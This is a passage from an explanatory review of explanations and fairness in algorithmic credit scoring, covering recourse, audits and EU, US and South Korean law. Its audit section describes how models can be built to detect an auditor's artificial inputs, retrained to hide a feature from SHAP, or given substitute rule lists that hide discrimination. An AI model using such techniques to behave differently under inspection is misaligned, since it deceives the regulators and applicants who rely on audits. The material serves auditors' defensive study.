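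In 2019, Gupta and colleagues proposed measuring this inequality as the difference between groups in how far their rejected members are, on average, from the model's decision boundary. They added a term to the model's training that reduces this difference. Developers can calculate the measure without waiting to see which borrowers repay.

Applicants who are equally far from the cut-off can need different amounts of effort to reach it, as with the two who each needed 5,000 euros. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argued in 2022 that a fair comparison must therefore consider cause and effect. If employers discriminate against group B, its members will find it harder to get the same pay rise, and a measure based only on the model's features will miss this. The remedy may then be action against the employers more than a different model. But to make this comparison, the lender would need to know what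 causes people to get pay rises, which is much harder to establish than their distance from a cut-off.

Comparing the typical effort recourse takes in each group also leaves out applicants who cannot reach the cut-off through any feasible change, so a lender should report their share separately. If 5% of rejected applicants in group A and 30% in group B are in this position, an average over the rest would make recourse in group B look much better than it is. Lenders can also manipulate counterfactual explanations to make recourse look more equal than it is.

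### Reasons that she cannot act on

Many explanations list the features that lowered a score the most, and applicants may take these lists as advice. Feature attribution, which produces them, was not designed to give advice. The features that lowered an applicant's score the most might include her age, the length of her credit history and a late payment three years ago, none of which she can change.

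Even a feature that an applicant can change may not help her get a loan. Suppose she asks for 10,000 euros and her income has the largest negative attribution. She could realistically earn up to 3,000 euros more, but even that would not get her the loan. The size of the loan has a small attribution, yet the lender would approve her if she asked for 6,000 euros or less. An explanation that lists the main reasons would direct her to her income, although she could qualify the same day by asking for a smaller loan.

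In 2024, Cheon and colleagues proposed ranking features by *responsiveness* instead. A feature's responsiveness is the probability that the applicant would get the result she wants if she changed only that feature, in some way open to her. If she could ask for any multiple of 1,000 euros from 1,000 to 9,000, six of the nine possible requests would succeed, so loan size has a responsiveness of 67%. Income has a responsiveness of zero. On lending data, they found that the usual lists of main reasons could highlight features with no responsiveness, and that some people who received these lists could not have changed the decision at all.

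Responsiveness is measured one feature at a time, so it would miss the combined change when an applicant needs both a slightly smaller loan and slightly less debt. Like any recourse method, it also depends on a correct description of what people can change. It doesn't help in judging fairness either. A lender that listed only responsive features could leave out a postcode that had lowered the applicant's score by 8 points, because she is unlikely to move house for a loan. The lender should give her the main reasons and the possible changes under separate headings, so that she does not mistake one for the other.

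### Do explanations help people to game the system?

A participant in the study by Binns and colleagues also feared that explanations would lead people to "game the algorithm", raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the lender adds points for a bank balance above 2,000 euros, and 100 people just below the cut-off score find out. They borrow the money from relatives for a day and all get loans. If only 55 of them repay, the lender loses money on a group it was right to turn down. It may respond by raising the cut-off score, which harms honest applicants who have no relatives to borrow from.

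Whether this happens depends on the feature. An applicant who pays off a debt raises her score and has more money left each month to repay the new loan, so the lender gains from telling her that paying it off would help. An account balance on a single day is easy to fake, which makes it weak evidence about repayment even if the lender keeps its use secret. The lender could instead use the average balance over a year and ask for bank statements.

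Secrecy also does harm. People with experienced advisers often find out what lenders look for, so hiding the rules mainly disadvantages everyone else. It also prevents honest applicants from planning, and Vredenburgh defends their interest in being able to plan. A counterfactual explanation is a reasonable compromise, because it gives an applicant one change that would get her approved and reveals little about the rest of the model. But if thousands of applicants share their explanations, someone could use them to reconstruct much of the model.

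The objection is therefore strongest for exact cut-offs on features that people can easily fake, and weak for debts or a long record of payments. Lenders can check which case applies to them by comparing borrowers who got a loan after following an explanation with borrowers who had the same score from the start. If the first group defaults more often, the changes they made probably raised their scores more than their ability to repay, and the lender should verify the features they changed more carefully or stop using them.

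## Can an auditor rely on explanations?

When the lender's developers run SHAP on their own model, they want to find its faults. An auditor, meaning a regulator or independent examiner who checks the system from outside, cannot assume that the lender's charts were made for that purpose. The lender decides what goes into them, and a fault could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The lender may choose the true explanation that suits it best, and may also have designed the explanation, or even the model, to mislead her.

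### The case against the lender's explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the developers' situation cooperative and the auditor's adversarial. They discuss after-the-fact explanations of single decisions, such as SHAP charts and counterfactuals, for models too complex to read. They consider these useful in cooperative settings and unsuitable in adversarial ones. Their argument has four premises:

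1. In a dispute, the lender gains from an explanation that nobody can contest.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so the lender can choose among many defensible explanations.
3. An auditor who cannot query the model, by submitting invented applicants and seeing the decisions, cannot check whether an explanation matches it.
4. An auditor who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly, and no longer needs the lender's explanation.

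The second premise matters most. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and often the people with whom the method compares an applicant. The earlier postcode model, which gives income and postcode equal weight, shows how much the last choice can matter. An applicant from group B has a postcode indicator of 0, like 80% of her group, and an income of 0.2, where the average in both groups is 0.5. SHAP explains her low score in two ways:

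| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with group B only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Her score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contribution of income | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Contribution of postcode | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Both columns are correct, but postcode is the main reason in one and income in the other. Counterfactual explanations offer even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found over 100 of them for each person in German credit records. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that people can often pick one that leaves out the sensitive features.

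The first premise is too strong for some lenders. A lender that expects regular inspections has a reason to be honest, and Bordt and colleagues accept that repeated dealings create this incentive. But an auditor can't tell in advance which lenders these are. She can weaken the second premise by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, so the lender chooses only the model.

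In the fourth premise, Bordt and colleagues also allow that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and runs them. Their argument is therefore more an objection to explanations that the lender supplies than to the methods themselves.

### How an unfair model can look fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) built short lists of rules that imitate a complex model but treat groups more equally. A dishonest company could present such a list as an explanation of its model and keep using the model. On US census data, the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best list agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions, but its gap was only 5.8 points.

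For example, the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. If a substitute rejects ten of the applicants the lender approved in A and approves ten of those it rejected in B, its approval rates are 50% and 40%. The substitute matches 180 of the lender's 200 decisions, but its gap is 10 percentage points instead of 30.

The deception was harder on records of US defendants. The gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but the rules agreed with only 74.8% of the model's predictions, so about one defendant in four could have noticed a contradiction. Deception is easier when each decision is explained separately, because the rules have to match only that decision. Aïvodji and colleagues found such rules for every rejected woman they tested in the census data, and the rules showed no unfairness among people similar to her. A follow-up, *Characterizing the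 risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that deceptive explanations can also work for people and models they were not built for, which makes them harder to detect.

A company can also disguise the model itself. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered versions of a person's record, many of which don't resemble any real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building models that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial records. One model judged real defendants by race alone. The disguise displaced race as the top-ranked feature in all of LIME's explanations of the test cases and 84% of SHAP's. A more elaborate disguise did so in only 67% of SHAP's.

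These models would have failed the simplest outcome test because their decisions followed race almost perfectly. Using more than one explanation method also helped, since the disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP. In later work that Bordt and colleagues cite, Slack and others showed that counterfactual explanations can be manipulated too.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) misled six explanation methods at once, including LIME and SHAP. Using four datasets, they retrained neural networks to be less sensitive to a chosen feature, with little change in accuracy. On the census data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the retraining and for almost nobody afterwards. The models' unfairness rose on some measures and fell on others.

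The retrained models in this last study did respond less to gender, so their explanations were not exactly false. They would still mislead an auditor who takes low importance as a sign of fairness, but so would an accurate chart of the postcode model.

### What a single applicant can find out

A rejected loan applicant usually sees one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that she cannot tell from these alone whether the explanation is a lie. They compare the lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

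Of all possible rules that use only permitted features, exactly half reject this applicant, because each rule that rejects her has an opposite that accepts her. The lender can reject her on forbidden grounds, then present any rule from that half as the one it used. If she checks the explanation against her record and her result, it will fit both.

Two people may be able to expose the lie by comparing their cases. If they have the same permitted features but get different decisions, the decisions cannot be based on those features alone. To measure how often such contradictions appear, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records. They treated employment, age, foreign-worker status, and a feature combining sex and marital status as forbidden. Replacing all four with another real person's values changed the decision in 4.25% of trials, and replacing only the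 feature combining sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

The chance of finding at least one contradiction in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the rate per trial. For p = 4.25%, an auditor needs about 106 trials to have a 99% chance, and for 0.27% she needs about 1,700. That is little work for someone who can query the model freely, but hopeless for an applicant with one letter. A model that discriminates more heavily would be easier to catch.

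The test detects only direct use of a forbidden feature. If the lender's model uses income and postcode, and the auditor counts postcode as permitted, no contradictory pair exists, no matter how unequal the approval rates are.

### Honest explanations that disagree

Explanations can also mislead an auditor when nobody intends to deceive her. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction for one person in the census data. SHAP gave age a large role, while a counterfactual method ranked capital gains first. The methods measure different things, such as the effect of small changes or the difference from other people, so both results may be correct. But an auditor who receives only one of them may assume it explains the prediction completely.

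Models of similar accuracy can also have different explanations. A linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions on medical records, but their SHAP explanations differed for a case on which they agreed. On the German credit records, fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactual explanations for one model also worked for another model of similar accuracy.

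These differences are less worrying if the models really use different features, as they may. But the lender had no strong reason to prefer one model to the other, so the reasons given to an applicant depend partly on an arbitrary choice. A more worrying result is that the SHAP charts for a model that detects breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same type of model trained on random labels.

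An auditor might hope to settle such disagreements by measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, a model's risk score might start at 50, rise by 30 if an applicant has late payments, heavy debts or both, and rise by another 10 for low income. An applicant with all three problems scores 90. One explanation blames her late payments and another her low income:

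| Test | Late payments | Low income | More faithful explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the named reason: does the score stay near 90? | 80 | 60 | Late payments |
| Remove only the named reason: does the score fall? | 90 | 80 | Low income |

The first test shows whether a reason is enough to produce most of the score, and the second shows whether the score depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to lower her score needs the second test, because clearing her late payments alone would not lower it.

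### Explanations that fit some groups better

*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. When the explanation is a simple model, researchers often measure fidelity as the share of decisions on which the two models agree. This average can be high even when the explanation matches the model poorly for a small group.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race, using two types of model, four explanation methods, and data on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. Rebalancing the data used to train the explanations narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not remove them. In a simulation without real decision-makers, larger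 fidelity gaps made decisions less equally accurate across groups.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also found that explanation quality differed between groups, and that these differences were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. An auditor should therefore ask for fidelity measurements for each group, especially if the lender uses such a model.

Fidelity gaps also affect whether an explanation shows the model's unfairness accurately. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a relation that, with m for the model's decisions and e for the explanation's, reads:

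gap(e) − gap(m) = mean_A(e − m) − mean_B(e − m)

Here the gap is the approval rate in group A minus the rate in group B. In the fairwashing example, the substitute's approval rate is 10 points too low in A and 10 points too high in B. The right side is therefore −10 − 10 = −20, which matches the 20-point drop in the gap.

The substitute agrees with the model on 90% of decisions in each group, so comparing fidelity between groups would reveal no problem. The auditor has to look at the direction of the errors, which requires the model's own decisions. With those, she could calculate the true gap without any explanation.

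Popoola and Sheppard require that explanations not depend on group among people who are alike in relevant respects. A method that gave vaguer or less accurate reasons to group B would fail this condition. But a lender that told every rejected applicant "your income was too low" would meet it whatever its model did, so an auditor also has to check fidelity, that is, whether the explanations match how the model reached its decisions.

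They also make the stronger claim that after-the-fact methods can never certify a decision process as fair, because data alone do not show what would have happened had a person belonged to another group. An auditor who can query the model can change the group and see how the output changes. But she cannot know which of the applicant's other features, such as job or postcode, would also have differed, so the claim holds for features that act as proxies for the group.

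### Testing outcomes instead

If explanations are this unreliable, the auditor could ignore them and compare approval and error rates across groups. This is the best defense against Slack and colleagues' disguised models, but it works only if she sees the decisions that real applicants get.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness metrics depend on the sample. The lender could publish 25 approvals and 25 rejections for each group, all taken from its real decisions. Every record would be true and both published approval rates would be 50%, although the real rates are 60% and 30%. The paper studies statistical tests meant to detect such selection and describes the field as an arms race.

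A company can also change its model's answers when it knows that an auditor is asking. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors use what they already know about the task to spot implausible answers. Auditors can also compare the answers with a second source, such as decisions that applicants report themselves. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested this on census data. The simulated company altered just enough answers to pass a common fairness threshold, and the check detected three kinds of manipulation in 57%, 70% and 80% of trials. The check can therefore help auditors decide whom to investigate further, but it misses too many cases to clear a company.

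None of these defences directly detects dishonesty in an explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* notes that large differences in fidelity between groups can be a warning sign, but that the fidelity of honest approximations also differs between groups, and that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely.

### How much access does the auditor need?

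Bordt and colleagues distinguish an auditor who can only query the system from one who also sees the code and training data. The following table adds weaker and stronger forms of access:

| The auditor has | She can check | She may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision and its explanation | Whether the explanation fits this case | Almost any other reason for the decision |
| Decisions that the lender selected | Approval rates in the selection | The real approval rates |
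| Free queries | Pairs of applicants, approval rates on her own sample, and explanations she generates herself | Different treatment of real applicants |
| The model, code and training data | Whether the code contains a disguise, and what retraining changes | Whether the lender picked a convenient model among equally good ones |
| Records of live decisions and repayments as well | Whether the live system matches the audited one, and some error rates | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

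More access also means more work for the auditor. Bordt and colleagues warn that, even with full disclosure, an auditor might not have enough staff to examine a system built by a large team.

A readable model would save much of this effort because it needs no approximate explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The misleading explanations that Aïvodji and colleagues produced were also short, readable rules, so an auditor who receives a readable model must confirm that it makes the real decisions, for instance by checking whether it reproduces them on past applications. The auditor must still compare outcomes across groups, because even a model with two clear rules can contain a proxy.

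### What explanations add

Once the auditor has good access, explanations that she generates herself can suggest why a gap exists. She can divide the gap among the features, as developers do, then investigate the feature that contributes most.

An auditor who can query the model can also check the lender's explanations. Suppose 200 rejection letters each state an income at which the applicant would have got the loan. The auditor enters those incomes, leaves everything else unchanged, and finds that the model approves 170 applicants and still rejects 30. Those 30 people received false advice, and if 25 of them belong to group B, the lender has misinformed one group more than the other. Approval rates would not reveal this, so Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call the explanations useless to an auditor with query access.

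Explanations in the broad sense, such as datasheets and records of design choices, cover parts of a system that an auditor cannot examine by querying it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside examiners assess how an organisation built a system as well as what it does. Examiners interview everyone from managers to the people affected, and compare the answers with data and test results. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early signs that the method finds problems specific to each system, but they did not compare it with an audit of outcomes alone.

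The auditor would not find the lender's error with temporary contracts through queries, but could learn of it by asking the people who entered the records.

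## What does the law require to be explained, to whom and when?

The law largely determines what an auditor and a rejected applicant can each demand from the lender. Suppose the lender operates in the EU, which has the most detailed rules. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*, along with many used in hiring, education and policing. It calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". A lender that builds its own model is both, so it owes some of the explanations to its own staff.

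### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

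The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system and the main duties of developers and deployers, up to Article 27. It does not cover Article 72, on monitoring, or Article 86, on the affected person's right to an explanation, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have no effect until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would therefore probably fail, although no provision settles the point.

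Systems already in use on the starting date may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launches its model in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, depending largely on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

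### What developers and deployers must explain to each other and to authorities

The authorities receive the longest explanation. Before release, the developer must write the technical documentation set out in Annex IV of the Act, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, any trade-offs, where the data came from and how it was labelled. The developer must also report the metrics it used to test for "potentially discriminatory impacts" and the system's accuracy for specific groups.

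These are explanations in the broad sense, and they cover even the earliest stages of the lifecycle. The file should include the lender's definition of a default and, if anyone has noticed it, the lender's practice of counting each renewed contract as a new job. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

An authority might not read the documentation until something goes wrong. Developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, and among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the national bodies that enforce equality law, treats the documentation as a source of evidence. Since the 2026 amendments to the Act, these bodies can obtain it through the authority that supervises AI products, which must request it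 from the developer or deployer if necessary. They can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power.

The deployer gets a shorter explanation. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. They have to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A lender that buys its model may therefore have to ask for error rates by group, and the seller could argue that including them is not appropriate.

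Article 14 requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system, such as loan officers, to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override a recommendation. In the experiments on decision-makers, explanations often failed to produce better overrides, so a lender could meet these requirements without making its decisions any fairer. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a mismatch in responsibility. The deployer must choose competent overseers, but the developer must make them aware of automation bias. Much of that bias comes from how the deployer organises the work, which the developer does not control.

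Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI to choose job applicants are exempt. A lender must describe how it will use the model, which groups the model may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The lender must send the results to the supervising authority, but the article does not require it to show them to loan applicants.

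The assessment must take into account what the developer disclosed under Article 13. If the developer left out error rates by group, the lender may overlook the most important risk to group B. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that for public bodies Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed, while developers' duties are the same throughout the EU. On that reading, a member state could require its public agencies to publish their assessments, but not require developers to report a particular fairness metric.

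Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, for as long as people use it, and to check that the system still complies. This requirement comes closest to the long-term fairness in the 2024 map, but it does not specify comparisons between groups. The 2026 amendments replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

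### What an applicant can ask for under the AI Act and the GDPR

Article 86 is the Act's main provision for affected persons. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

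This right can apply even when a human makes the decision. According to recital 171, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, which could include those of a loan officer who usually follows the score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU law already largely does so for loan applicants.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them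 to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

The word "solely" could have made these rights easy to avoid. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

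The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have had to explain the score because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not have given a useful explanation because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling does not specify how much weight the lender must give the score. A decision may fall outside Article 22 if an officer considers the score alongside several other documents.

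### What an intelligible explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court turned to what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost. It still gave her no adequate explanation, and the city authorities that had to enforce the ruling declined to act because they thought the company had disclosed enough. CK then went to a court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" means.

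The Court answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how, so that she can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would suffice. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

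That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. To follow it, the lender might list the data it used and tell an applicant how many years in her current job would have got her the loan. This could expose a mistake in her record but might not reveal discrimination.

The word "actually" also rules out a substitute that merely agrees with most of the lender's decisions, as in the fairwashing example. But the applicant cannot check for herself whether the lender's reasons came from such a substitute.

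The Court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret, and that a national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This lets someone with more expertise than the applicant examine the model, but only after a dispute has begun.

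Loan applicants in the EU now also have more specific rights under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and request a review by a person. A lender that rejects her must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the decision. These rights apply even when the processing is not the sole basis for the decision, so they cover the loan officer's borderline cases too.

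### The United States and South Korea

US lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting applicants since the 1970s, whether or not they use AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it rejects her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the rejection relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can dispute errors.

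Most applicants thus hear about reasons without having to know their rights, an advantage over the EU's system, where people must request an explanation. But the reasons contain less information. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" would be enough, though an applicant might not realise from this that the lender had recorded four months instead of six years. The lender also does not have to tell her what would have led to approval.

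A Senate committee did connect these notices with fairness, arguing in 1976 that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This deterrence could work even if no applicant ever detects discrimination from her letter. It is more plausible for a loan officer who would have to write down a prejudice than for the developers of a model that discriminates through a proxy, because they may not know about the problem.

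South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, including loan screening. As far as is technically feasible, companies must plan how to explain a system's results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data. The feasibility condition gives companies with complex models some room to explain less. The Act also sets out the principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result. Unlike the EU, South Korea already has a general AI law whose explanation duties for high-impact systems apply, but there is still little experience of enforcement because the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

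### Who must explain what, and when

| Duty | From | To | Stage | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Developer | Authorities | Before release, then kept up to date | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions | Developer | Deployer | Before deployment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: means of oversight | Developer | Decision-maker, through the deployer | Built in before release, for use with each decision | From 2 December 2027 |
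| AI Act, Article 27: impact assessment | Deployer | Authority | Before first use | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring | Developer | Its own staff, with the plan in the file for authorities | During use | Formally since 2 August 2026, but of little practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Deployer | Affected person | After a decision, on request | As for Article 72 |
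| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation that makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | Affected person | Mainly after a decision, on request | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Lender | Applicant | After the assessment | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
| US notices of rejection | Lender | Applicant | After the decision, normally within 30 days of the application | In force |
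| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Company that develops or offers the system | Users and affected persons | Planned before use, given afterwards | In force, with a delay on fines |

The authorities can learn most about the early stages, when choices are easiest to change, while affected persons mostly learn about decisions that have already gone against them. None of these duties requires the lender to ask applicants what it should predict or which features it should use. People whose past loans were used to train the model can ask under the GDPR what data the lender holds about them and why, but they have no right to know how much their records influenced anyone's score.

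### Does any explanation have to show that the system is fair?

None of these laws requires the explanation given to an affected person to show that the system treats groups fairly. Article 86 covers the main elements of one decision, the GDPR covers the procedure applied to one person's data, and the US notice covers the reasons for one rejection. The lender could meet all three explanation requirements while rejecting 40% of the reliable payers in group B and 20% of those in group A.

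The AI Act comes closest in the duties developers owe to authorities. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must then report the metrics in the technical documentation. But the Act does not prescribe a metric, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that it gives no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable. They doubt that the technical standards now being prepared will settle every such question.

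The lender example shows how much this leaves open. Reporting accuracy by group, as Annex IV requires, would give reassuring figures. The model is right about 76 of the 100 applicants in group A (48 it approves who repay and 28 it rejects who would default) and 78 of the 100 in group B (24 and 54). Accuracy is slightly higher in group B, even though its reliable payers are twice as likely to be rejected, because more of its applicants would default and the model rejects most of them. Predictive parity also holds, since 80% of approved applicants in each group repay. The disparity appears only in the true positive rates, which are 80% in group A and 60% in group B. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) cites work on "fairness hacking", in which developers choose whichever metric makes a system look fair.

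The lender also needs to know who belongs to which group. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which lets developers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not suffice, restrict access, and delete the data afterwards. Deployers may do this, but the article expressly gives them no duty to look for bias. In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex for loans other than mortgages, with an exception for some voluntary self-tests. A US lender can therefore be required to explain each rejection without having the data to compare rejections across groups.

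Non-discrimination law could fill the gap, but a loan applicant first has to find evidence. EU equality directives shift the burden of proof to the lender once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a Russian-born engineer twice applied for a job at a German company, which rejected her without an interview or any reasons. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, although a national court could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything. A rejected loan applicant today can find out much more about her own case, but none of these rights gives her the error rates that would show a pattern. An equality body might find those rates in the technical documentation, if it obtains it.

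### How fairness metrics and non-discrimination law diverge

Even complete statistics would not settle whether the lender had broken the law. Meding points out that "fairness" is not a specific legal term. The nearest legal concept is non-discrimination, which EU law divides into two main kinds. *Direct* discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, even unintentionally. *Indirect* discrimination means that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

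A fairness metric does not test whether a gap is justified. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, an ethnic minority. This gap violates demographic parity, but a court might accept it if the lender showed that its criteria were necessary to predict repayment. A court could also find a much smaller gap unlawful if the lender had an equally good alternative that did less harm. EU law sets no general percentage at which a gap becomes unlawful.

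The lender can also improve a metric in a way that breaks the law. For example, it could equalise the true positive rates by lowering the cut-off for group B alone. An applicant from group A with a score of 65 would then be rejected, while one from group B with the same score would get a loan. This treats applicants differently because of their ethnicity, and could be direct discrimination against the rejected applicant. EU law allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, but it does not give lenders general permission to use separate cut-offs.

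Developers can compute a fairness metric for any group they can identify, such as unskilled workers, but the equality directives cover only certain characteristics. Meding notes that it is also unsettled how far the Court of Justice recognises *intersectional* discrimination, for instance against older women, as a distinct form.

Explanations can still matter in court, when the lender has to justify a disadvantage. If the lender had known about the error with temporary contracts and left the records uncorrected, it would struggle to argue that the job-history feature was necessary in that form. The applicant's letter would not contain this evidence, so she or her lawyer would need the developers' SHAP analysis, and no law discussed here gives her a direct right to it.

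## What changes when the system is a language model?

Unlike the lender's developers, the company that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually doesn't know what decisions its model will be used for or whom they will affect. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, so people can use the same one to write stories, answer medical questions or screen job applications. The company can't name one fairness goal for all these uses, and it may never learn who needs an explanation or who benefits from one.

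Deck and colleagues raise this problem at the end of their 2024 paper, using the example of Google's chatbot Gemini, which produced inaccurate historical images after a misdirected attempt to make its output fairer. The possible harm lay in how the images represented groups of people. There were no approval rates to compare because Gemini did not reject anyone, and the users who requested the images were also the people affected. Deck and colleagues add that people who build their own chatbots with ChatGPT are no longer "just users", since they also decide how a system treats others.

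Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request at a job interview, and it suggests less than it would to a man. She is the user, the decision-maker and the affected person. She can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but she can't see the answers men receive, and there is no intermediary, such as a bank or employer, to whom she can complain.

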